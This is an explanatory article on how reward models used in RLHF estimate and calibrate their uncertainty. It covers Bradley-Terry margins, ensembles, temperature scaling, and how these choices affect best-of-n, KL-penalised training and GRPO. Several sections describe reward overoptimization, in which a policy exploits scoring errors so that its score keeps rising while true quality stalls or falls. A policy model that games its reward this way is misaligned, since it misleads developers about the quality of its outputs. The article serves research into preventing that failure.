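# Calibrated uncertainty in reward models and the optimization that relies on it

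## What do a reward model's margins and variances claim?

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers train it on people's judgments and then use it in place of those people. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes RLHF as a pipeline in which developers first fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, next fit a reward model to human preferences, and then train the language model toward responses that score well. Researchers call the language model in this last stage the policy.

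A reward model's score doesn't show how reliable it is. Many methods therefore use the gap between two scores, or an estimated variance, as a measure of confidence. Some use this measure to penalize uncertain scores during training or to choose cautiously among candidate responses. Others use it to choose which pairs humans label next or to send hard comparisons to a stronger judge. If the measure is wrong, each of these methods fails in a different way.

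### Preference comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Most people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so the training data consist mainly of comparisons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. A comparison in this form includes the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not how much better the winner was.

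The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the margin, the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, so the margin is the natural logarithm of the odds. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1.1 gives about 75%, and 2.2 gives about 90%. The margin of 1.1 gives about 75% because it is roughly the logarithm of 3, and odds of three to one are a probability of 75%.

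Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to minimize −log σ(margin of the winner over the loser), averaged over the data. When the model gives the favoured response a 75% chance of winning, the loss is 0.29 if that response wins and 1.39 if it loses. If people choose A in 75 out of 100 comparisons of the same kind, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1.1, and a larger or smaller margin raises it. Training therefore pushes the model toward margins that match the observed odds, at least on the training data.

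Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the formula also treats a response's worth to a particular judge as its score plus a random term, which has the same distribution for every response. Disagreement among judges can therefore appear only as a smaller margin. A margin near zero may mean that everyone finds the two responses about equally good, or that half the judges strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. The margin also doesn't reflect how many comparisons support it, so a well-tested 75% looks the same as a 75% that the model extrapolated and happened to get right.

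### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among all comparisons where it gives the favoured response a 75% chance of winning, that response should win 75% of the time. To check this, researchers sort comparisons into bins by predicted probability and plot the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between prediction and frequency across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the comparisons.

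Suppose a reward model gives these results on 1,000 comparisons:

| Predicted probability for the favoured response | Comparisons | Average prediction | Share won by the favoured response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 400 | 58% | 56% | 2 points |
| 65–85% | 350 | 75% | 68% | 7 points |
| 85–100% | 250 | 93% | 81% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.25 × 12 = 6.25 percentage points, or about 0.06. The model is overconfident, and the gap is largest for its most confident predictions.

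Comparisons have a quirk that ordinary classification lacks. "A beats B" and "B loses to A" are the same fact, and many datasets list the preferred response first, so a careless analyst would find that every label is a win. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts each pair in both orders. The resulting diagram is symmetric about its midpoint, and overconfidence shows up as a line that is too flat: above the diagonal on the left half, below it on the right. (The reward models in that comparison mostly had an ECE below 0.1.)

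A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is nearly useless for finding mistakes. The model in the table picks the winner in about 66% of comparisons. A second model that picked the same winners but gave each one a probability of 66% would have the same accuracy and an ECE near zero, but its confidence would not show which picks were more likely to be wrong. The model in the table is overconfident, but its confidence does help identify likely mistakes, since it is wrong in 44% of the comparisons in its lowest bin and only 19% in its highest. Improving a model's accuracy, calibration or ability to rank errors by confidence need not improve the other two.

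A bin's average can also hide errors that differ between kinds of prompt. A model might be right on 75% of the comparisons in its 75% bin because it is right on 90% of the factual questions there and 60% of the requests for poems. The bin's point sits on the diagonal, but 75% is the wrong probability for every comparison in the bin. Global recalibration applies one correction to all predictions, such as dividing every margin by the same number. It cannot fix this problem because poems and factual questions with the same margin receive the same correction. Such a model lacks response-level calibration, meaning uncertainty that is right for each kind of response.

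Gleave and Irving (2022) found this sort of split in an early experiment, reported in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained ensembles of several reward models on human comparisons of summaries, and the predicted probabilities were well calibrated in a ten-bin diagram. To test the variance (the disagreement within an ensemble) separately, they generated labels with a reward model trained on all the human data, so that the true probability of every label was known, and measured how far the ensemble's predictions were from it. The rank correlation between variance and error was at most 0.36, so the variance was a poor guide to where the errors lay.

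### Aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and score spread

A prediction of 50% can have two different causes. Gleave and Irving define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible randomness in the process that generates the data. For preferences, this means real disagreement or noise among the people judging. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. When people are evenly split over two jokes, ten thousand more labels will only confirm the split, but a few hundred may be enough to settle a comparison of legal briefs for a reward model that was never trained on any.

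An ensemble can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For a label that is either 1 or 0, the total variance is the sum of the variance of the members' predictions p, which is the epistemic part, and the average of p(1 − p) over the members, which is the aleatoric part. If two members both predict 50%, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one predicts 5% and the other 95%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of it is epistemic. The averaged margin is the same in both cases.

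How much of the uncertainty is in the score depends on the statistical model. *RewardUQ* explains that under plain Bradley-Terry, all the aleatoric uncertainty is in the random label, and the score has only epistemic uncertainty. Some other reward models add random noise to the score itself, whose size varies by response, so their scores also have aleatoric uncertainty.

The word "variance" is also used in this literature for score spread, which is how much the scores differ among the responses that a policy gives to one prompt. Estimate variance is how uncertain the reward model is about the score of one response. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls score spread "reward variance" and proves that a policy learns slowly when it is small. This can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model, because accuracy depends only on the order of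 the scores. Score spread does not measure uncertainty. Four responses may have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 that are all known precisely, or scores that are all close to 2 and uncertain.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, uses score spread to scale its updates. It samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from each response. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with a group of four responses to a request for a brief tip. A bloated response gets a spurious score of 20, a good short one gets 8, and the group mean is 9. The bloated response's advantage is +1.66 and the good one's is −0.15. The standard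 deviation measures how much scores vary within the group, not the uncertainty of each score, so dividing by it doesn't discount the doubtful 20.

### Ways of estimating the variance of a score

Ensembles are the most common method. A developer trains several reward models, or several output heads on one shared language model, from different random starting points. The mean of their scores becomes the final score, and the standard deviation becomes its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* covers ensembles of 20 small heads and of 8 sets of low-rank adapters, which are compact add-on weights. It also covers dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network at each prediction to approximate an ensemble with less compute. If all the members make the same error, their disagreement cannot reveal it. Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble did badly because every member started from the same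 pretrained model.

A Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. The developer freezes the language model, fits only a linear head on its internal features, and treats the head's weights as uncertain. Their distribution is a bell curve centred on the best fit, narrow in directions where the training loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. For a response with feature vector z, the uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H is built from the feature differences between the two responses in every training pair. The uncertainty is small along directions in which many training pairs differed and large along directions in which none did. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* adopts, H does not depend on which response annotators preferred, so their disagreements cannot change it and the measure is epistemic by construction.

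Mean-and-variance heads give each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s. The probability that A beats B is then Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard deviation describes the scatter of people's judgments, so it is aleatoric. More labels would make the estimate of it more precise but would not shrink it. Comparisons alone cannot determine its size because, as Fang and colleagues point out, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They add two coarse labels per response, which record whether it meets a low quality threshold and whether it meets a high one. The probabilities of meeting the two thresholds give two equations that can be solved for r and s.

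Other reward models output a distribution of scores. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trains one to predict quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings should fall. Pan and colleagues use the median as the score and the width of an interval between quantiles as the uncertainty. They then adjust the interval by conformal prediction. On held-out responses with known ratings, they count how many neighbouring quantile bands are needed to cover each rating, then fix the number that covers the target share of ratings, say 90%.

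This procedure guarantees coverage only on average across responses. The guarantee could hold even if the intervals covered 99% of the ratings for easy responses and 60% for hard ones. Coverage is guaranteed for each individual response only in the limit, and only if the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and the ratings for each response have a single peak. Even the average guarantee assumes that new responses are statistically similar to the held-out ones, but a policy's responses become less similar to them as it trains.

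### The constant that comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the margins unchanged, and therefore the probabilities and the training loss too. Comparisons therefore fix scores only up to a constant, which can differ for each prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write this constant as C(x), where x is the prompt.

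An arbitrary constant added to the scores is harmless when a single reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt. It is a problem in an ensemble, because each member may learn a different constant. Suppose one member scores response A at 3.0 and response B at 1.9, and another scores them at −1.0 and −2.1. Both have a margin of 1.1 and predict a 75% chance that A is preferred. They agree on everything that can be learned from the comparisons, but their scores for A differ by 4 points, so the ensemble would have a large estimate variance. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, conclude that estimating the uncertainty of single scores from comparisons is an ill-posed problem, because high variance may reflect real uncertainty or merely different versions of the same solution.

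The constants do not always cancel, even when all the candidates answer the same prompt. Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble scores A at 2 and B at 1, and the other scores A at −2 and B at −1. Their opposite rankings are a real disagreement about the pair, but the raw scores also make A look twice as uncertain as B, and that difference comes from the constants. Adding 3 to both of the second member's scores changes none of its preferences but makes A and B look equally uncertain. The constants also distort rules that take the lowest or the median score in an ensemble. If one member has a very low constant for a prompt, the minimum is that member's score for every candidate.

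Eisenstein and colleagues counter this by adding a centring term to the training loss, a small multiple of (score of winner + score of loser)², which pulls the two scores of each training pair toward opposite sides of zero. In the example with margins of 1.1, both members would move toward 0.55 for A and −0.55 for B, and the false disagreement would vanish. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, although its own search over settings chose a weight of zero for some of the ensembles of heads. The term acts on training pairs, so its effect on unfamiliar prompts depends on how well the centring carries over.

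Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by using a pairwise model, which takes the prompt and both responses together and outputs a margin directly. This removes the constant, so the uncertainty is about a well-defined question, which response people prefer. Their model divides the raw margin by a factor that grows with the pair's distance from the training data. They interpret the raw margin as aleatoric uncertainty and the factor as epistemic uncertainty. The model can't score a single response on its own, so evaluating a group of responses takes many comparisons. Numerical ratings of individual responses would also fix the constant, but they are scarcer.

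### Optimizing against a reward model

Developers put a reward model to work in two main ways. Best-of-n needs no further training: the policy draws n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest score goes to the user. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so as to maximize

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy).

Here, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the current policy's responses, of the log ratio of each response's current probability to its probability under the starting policy. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Best-of-n also departs from the starting policy, by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

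Both methods search for high scores, and a high score may come from a good response or from an error in the response's favour. If each score were the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any gain in score would be a gain in true quality. True quality would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. In overoptimization, however, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Simple noise can't explain this, so there must be another cause, such as errors that grow as the policy's responses move away from the training data.

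Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, as the measure of true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held out 10% for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models and recorded the gold score as they did so. Because only differences between scores are meaningful, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

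The gold score first rose and then fell. Best-of-n followed the curve d(a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b), and reinforcement learning followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b varied smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger models reached higher peaks. Adding a KL term acted much like stopping early, since it limited how far the policy moved without raising the gold score at a given distance. A KL term contains no information about which scores are wrong, and estimates of uncertainty are supposed to provide it.

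Collecting more comparisons improves the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and raised the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some runs with noisy labels, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

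In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the response with the higher gold score always won the label, so the data contained no disagreement between judges and no aleatoric uncertainty. Aouad and colleagues also ran a version with random labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, but the noise came from the Bradley-Terry formula, not from people with different tastes. The noiseless test would not expose a method that mistakes human disagreement for ignorance, so such a method could look better there than it would with real annotators.

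## When does recalibrating a reward model change a decision at all?

Developers usually correct an overconfident reward model with temperature scaling. They find the number T for which the margins on held-out comparisons, divided by T, best predict the labels, and then divide every margin by T from then on. A T above 1 pulls all the probabilities toward 50%. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, if we treat each comparison as having its bin's average prediction, T = 1.6 changes the predictions of 58%, 75% and 93% to about 55%, 67% and 83%. The observed shares were 56%, 68% and 81%, so the ECE falls from 6.25 percentage points to about 1.5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports similar gains for ordinary classifiers, with ECE typically falling from 0.10–0.15 to 0.02–0.04.

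The corrected model still gives the same winner in all 1,000 comparisons, because dividing a margin by 1.6 doesn't change its sign. Whether anything else changes depends on how the developer uses the scores.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n with a single reward model depends only on the order of the scores. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that when ties are negligible, best-of-n returns a response with exactly n × C^(n−1) times its original probability, where C is the probability that the response outscores a random draw from the policy. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change C, so it doesn't change the output of best-of-n.

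The transformation can even differ from prompt to prompt, because best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Miscalibration that varies by prompt therefore doesn't harm best-of-n, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* lists it among the problems that a single global fit cannot correct. Only ranking errors harm best-of-n, especially those that put a bad response at the top. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-n, however it spaces the scores.

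Recalibrating can change the decision when the selection rule is softer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a rule that picks a candidate at random, favouring high scores by an amount that depends on a temperature. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising the temperature, so it can change which candidate is picked. In that analysis, the error is lowest at an intermediate temperature, which is higher when the reward model is further from the true reward.

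### Training with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning the sizes of the scores matter, but only relative to the KL coefficient. Dividing the scores by T turns the objective into

average score / T − β × KL = (1/T) × (average score − Tβ × KL).

The factor 1/T in front does not affect which policy is best, so dividing the scores by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T. With T = 1.6, a developer who keeps β at 0.05 gets the policy that the original scores would have given at β = 0.08. Lowering β to 0.05/1.6, or about 0.03, restores the original policy.

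The formula for the best policy shows the same thing. It gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) notes that the score and β enter only through their ratio. A constant added to every score for a prompt also cancels, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

This trade between T and β works only if T is the same for every prompt. Matrenok and colleagues show the effect of a scale that varies by prompt. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they study pass@k, an objective that counts a prompt as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that the best policy for pass@k is the ordinary one with β replaced by β / (k(1 − p)^(k−1)), where p is the best policy's success rate on the prompt. For k = 4, the effective coefficient is about half of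 β on a prompt with a 20% success rate and 250 times β on one with a 90% success rate. This moves training effort from easy prompts to hard ones.

A miscalibrated reward model can have the same effect as using a different β for different kinds of prompts. If its margins are twice as large as they should be on requests for poems and correct on factual questions, training proceeds as if β were half as large for poems. The policy then moves further from its starting point on poems than it would with correct margins, and no single value of β can correct this without also changing training on factual questions.

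### Group standardization

GRPO standardizes scores within each group, which cancels any shift or change of scale that applies to the whole group. In the earlier example of a brief tip, halving every score would also halve the group's mean and standard deviation, so the advantages would still be +1.66 and −0.15. GRPO normally adds its KL term separately, after standardizing the scores, so T drops out instead of trading off against β. The only exception is the effect of a tiny constant that many implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Dr. GRPO, a variant, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the scores matters again. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies division by the standard deviation as the difference that matters between such methods.

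Standardization also discards information that a well-calibrated model would provide. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two responses, standardization keeps only the sign of the score difference. A pair with a predicted probability of 51% and a pair with 99% produce advantages of the same size. Even perfect response-level calibration of the margins would not change these advantages unless it reversed a ranking. In larger groups, standardization preserves the relative spacing of the scores, so errors in that spacing still affect training.

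*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes how dividing by a group's standard deviation can cause problems in a recommender system. The reward for a recommended item is the share of people who named it. Suppose that 40 people responded and that only one list in a group contains an item that one of them named. The group's standard deviation is so small that this item gets the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One training run diverged under this scaling, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. This is a worst case, since another run, which controlled the length of the lists, trained normally. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would still cancel a global T, but it would preserve the contrast between groups with large differences and groups with trivial ones.

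### Queries, deferral and variance penalties

If a developer asks people to label the pairs with the smallest absolute margins, dividing every margin by the same temperature T does not change which pairs are chosen. These are also the pairs whose predicted probabilities are closest to 50%. But this method compares pairs from different prompts, so if a reward model's margins are too large on legal questions, it will omit legal pairs that needed a label. A global T will not correct this.

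Rescaling the margins also leaves deferral decisions unchanged when the developer sets the threshold from labelled data. Suppose the system accepts a verdict if the absolute margin exceeds a threshold chosen so that 90% of accepted verdicts are right. Dividing every margin by 1.6 also divides that threshold by 1.6, so the system accepts the same verdicts.

Global recalibration does change decisions directly when the system treats the reported probability as accurate, as it does when the threshold is set by weighing the harm of mistakes against the burden of referrals. A rule that accepts verdicts at 90% requires a raw margin of 2.2 before recalibration. After temperature scaling with T = 1.6, the rule requires a raw margin of 3.5, which the uncorrected model would have reported as 97%. Comparisons with raw margins between 2.2 and 3.5 therefore move from accepted to deferred.

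Some methods rank responses by mean − λ × variance, where λ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty. Dividing the scores by T divides the mean by T but the variance by T², so the penalty shrinks relative to the mean when T > 1. Suppose response A has a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 1.0, and response B has a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 0.2. With λ = 1, A gets 2.0 and B gets 2.2, so B ranks higher. After division by T = 2, A gets 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 and B gets 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15, so A ranks higher. Raising λ from 1 to 2 gives A 1.0 and B 1.1, which puts B first again. Changing λ to Tλ always restores the original ranking. A penalty based on the standard deviation doesn't need this adjustment, because the standard deviation is also divided by T.

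| Use | Number it depends on | What leaves it unchanged | What error harms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with one reward model | Order of the scores for one prompt | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt | A bad response ranked at the top |
| Training with a KL penalty | Score differences divided by β | Adding a constant for each prompt; dividing scores and β by the same T | Wrong differences between responses; a scale that varies by prompt |
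| Training with group standardization | Each score's position relative to its group's mean and standard deviation | Shifting or rescaling the scores, separately for each prompt | Wrong order or spacing within a group; trivial differences blown up |
| Querying the smallest margins | Order of absolute margins across prompts | Dividing every margin by T | Margins too large or too small for some kinds of prompt |
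| Deferral, threshold retuned on labels | Order of absolute margins across prompts | Dividing every margin by T | Confident mistakes on some kinds of prompt |
| Deferral, threshold at face value | The probability itself | No change of scale | Any miscalibration, including a global one |
| Mean − λ × variance | Mean and variance of each response's score | Dividing scores by T and multiplying λ by T | Low variance on a response whose score is much too high |

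A global correction therefore changes decisions when someone uses a probability as stated, or when a parameter chosen for the old scale, such as β or λ, is left unchanged. A developer who retunes those parameters will mostly make the same decisions as before. The errors that retuning cannot remove are those that differ between responses or between prompts. Average ECE is a poor measure of these errors because a single temperature T can lower it sharply without correcting them.

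### Score spread and the speed of training

The trade between T and β concerns the best policy that training could reach. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and the spread of scores affects how far it gets. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of a response in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the objective is almost flat around the starting policy and the gradient is close to zero.

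Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores under the starting policy, averaged over prompts. The bound does not include the reward model's accuracy, and it holds whether progress is measured by the model's own score or by true quality. V depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

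They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models, with a stronger one as the gold reward model. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from elsewhere. These five ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, and their score variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth was the gold model with its scores compressed but their order unchanged, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training against this sixth model raised the gold score more slowly than training against less accurate ones, even though the sixth model would have chosen the same responses as the gold model in best-of-n.

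After one pass through the data, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with score variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but have low score variance, so the negative correlation is no reason to prefer inaccurate models. In longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

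Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so their results reflect how well each model separates typical responses, not the units of its scores. The theorem also covers a change of units. Dividing all scores by T divides their variance by T², so T = 1.6 cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.6 and raises the theorem's minimum training time by about 37%.

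Shrinking the margins without adjusting β therefore slows early training, because the part of the gradient that comes from the scores is 1.6 times smaller. Optimizers such as Adam undo much of this slowdown, since they rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients. The KL penalty also becomes 1.6 times stronger relative to the scores, so the policy settles closer to where it started. Both effects can make it look as if calibration fixed overoptimization, since a policy that has moved less has had less opportunity to exploit errors. A developer could get the same result from the uncorrected model by raising β and training more slowly. Before crediting calibration with the improvement, researchers need to retune β for both models or compare their policies at the same KL divergence.

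How much harm a scoring error does in training also depends on which response it affects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy trained on a single prompt with exact gradients. A wrong score that is below the policy's initial average usually does little harm, because training makes that response less likely anyway. The exception is when the response is in fact the best one. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help if it is much more likely than the best one, because training could otherwise get stuck on it for a long time. Errors on very improbable responses are also harmless at first, but this guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so it does little to rule out overoptimization, in which long training finds responses that were once rare. Shang and colleagues also built versions of ranking accuracy that weight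 mistakes by their likely harm. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### "Calibrated reward" as a rank or win rate

Some papers instead use "calibrated reward" to mean a score converted into a rank or a win rate against a reference policy, usually the starting policy. In InfAlign, the method of Balashankar and colleagues, the calibrated reward of a response is the probability that it outscores a random response from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. They estimate it by drawing 100 reference responses per prompt and counting how many the response beats. With 95% probability, all the estimates for a prompt are then within about 0.14 of the exact values.

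This conversion to ranks uses no human labels and does not check any probability against an observed frequency. A reward model that simply prefers longer answers would still get perfectly regular ranks. Temperature scaling the original scores first does not change the ranks, because no increasing transformation does.

Replacing scores with ranks does change training, because the conversion is not linear. Suppose four equally likely responses have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Under the formula for the best policy, the log odds of the top response over the second are 7/β, and those of the second over the third are 1/β. Converted to ranks, the scores become 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so both log odds become 0.25/β. Changing β could not have the same effect, because it multiplies all the log odds by the same number and leaves their ratio at seven to one. The top response still ranks first after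 the conversion but loses most of its advantage, which is useful if the 10 is spurious but discards real information if the response is far better than the others.

Ranks also give every prompt the same score spread at the start, because the ranks of the reference policy's responses are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. No prompt then starts with the low score spread that worries Razin and colleagues. But a prompt whose responses are all about equally good gets as much spread as any other, and its ranks may be mostly noise.

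Balashankar and colleagues prove that training on the ranks maximizes the win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the same reward model, for a given KL penalty. In their experiments, which used a larger model as the judge, training on ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than existing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and about the same trade-off on summarization. Its win rates were close to those of GRPO, which also removes each prompt's reward scale.

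They also report that calibrated reward models are less affected by spurious cues. They added a stock phrase such as "Sure" to preferred responses in the training data and to rejected ones in the test data, and the calibrated models kept more of their accuracy. Converting scores to exact ranks cannot change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so this gain must have come from some other difference between the models.

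In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea, CaPO, to image generators. They draw 16 images per prompt and compute a win rate for each image by averaging σ(margin) over the other 15. One motive is that different reward models score in different ranges, so a plain sum lets one dominate, whereas win rates all lie between 0 and 1.

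CaPO's win rates, unlike InfAlign's ranks, depend on the scale of the scores. When margins are very large, σ is close to 0 or 1, so the win rates are almost ranks. σ is nearly linear for small margins, which makes the win rates almost the original scores. For three images with scores of 0, 1 and 5, the gap between the top two win rates is 2.6 times the gap between the bottom two. Dividing the scores by 2 raises this ratio to 3.7. A global T therefore changes what the image generator learns from CaPO, and retuning β cannot undo the change.

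Lee and colleagues compared CaPO with DPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected images, and with IPO, a variant that aims for the same gap in every pair. When they trained the image generator SDXL on an aesthetics score alone, CaPO's images beat the original model's on aesthetics 83.1% of the time, against 81.8% for DPO and 76.1% for IPO. CaPO also lost the least on how well the image matched the prompt, which this training did not reward, with a win rate of 49.6% against 46.4% for DPO and 48.5% for IPO. But neither DPO nor IPO uses how much better the preferred image scored, so CaPO's advantage may come from using the size of the difference at all, rather than from expressing it as a win rate.

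## How well calibrated are reward models, before and during optimization?

Reward models can be well calibrated on responses that resemble their training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using reward models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with language models and at each turn chose the more helpful of two responses, or the more harmful one if their task was to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers checked whether the higher-scoring response in held-out comparisons won as often as the sigmoid of the difference in scores predicted. For a reward model trained on helpfulness alone, the win rates matched these predictions very closely. A model that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, as its higher-scoring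 responses won a little more often than predicted.

Bai and colleagues took this as a reason to trust the scores as rewards. If a trained policy's response scores 1.1 points above the starting policy's, people should prefer it about 75% of the time. They said this holds only if the responses resemble the training data and the scores stay within the range that the calibration test covered. Reinforcement learning makes both conditions harder to meet. In one of their runs, the policy's helpfulness scores stayed in the usual range of the training data, but its harmlessness scores reached the upper tail.

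They also report that calibration worsens at higher scores. When they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. That drop alone doesn't prove miscalibration, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, so even a calibrated model would be less accurate on such pairs. Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which they split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the model used for optimization gave higher scores, in one experiment after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust, but the test cannot detect errors that both reward models share.

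### Current measurements

*RewardUQ* compares four of the methods described earlier: ensembles of small heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout, and a Laplace approximation on a linear head. It trains the models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tests them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs in chat, safety and reasoning. The ECEs mentioned earlier are low, typically below 0.1, partly because one criterion for choosing settings was an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data.

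ECE tests only the predicted probability, which comes from the mean scores, so the estimate variance could be useless without affecting ECE. *RewardUQ* therefore also builds an interval around each score, spanning the mean plus or minus a multiple of the estimated uncertainty. It calls a verdict confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons in which the verdict is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share in which it is confident and wrong. The table shows how interval width could affect these rates in 1,000 comparisons.

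| Intervals | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Not confident, right | Not confident, wrong | Confident verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 450 | 50 | 300 | 200 | 90% |
| Narrow | 600 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 86% |

The mean scores are the same in both rows, so the accuracy is 75% and the ECE is identical. *RewardUQ* combines the rates into a ranking score, which here is

confident and right / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident and wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × right).

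The wide intervals score 0.44 and the narrow ones 0.50, even though the narrow ones produce twice as many confident mistakes. A developer who needs confident verdicts to be right 90% of the time would prefer the wide ones. The benchmark's ranking of methods depends on this trade-off and on the multiple that sets the interval width, which was 2 for the ensemble of heads and dropout but 0.5 for the linear head.

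The linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one training dataset. The language model's size and starting point mattered more than the method. The linear head and the ensemble of heads both keep the language model frozen, and they did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million pairs. With a general-purpose language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the model itself.

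*RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing gains from larger models to overconfidence. As model size increased, the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. But both changes make confident verdicts more reliable. The share of the remaining mistakes that are confident may still grow with size, and the ranking score penalizes this. The reliability diagrams do not show a simple trend either. A 0.6-billion-parameter model's predictions clustered near 50%, and its few confident ones were slightly overconfident.

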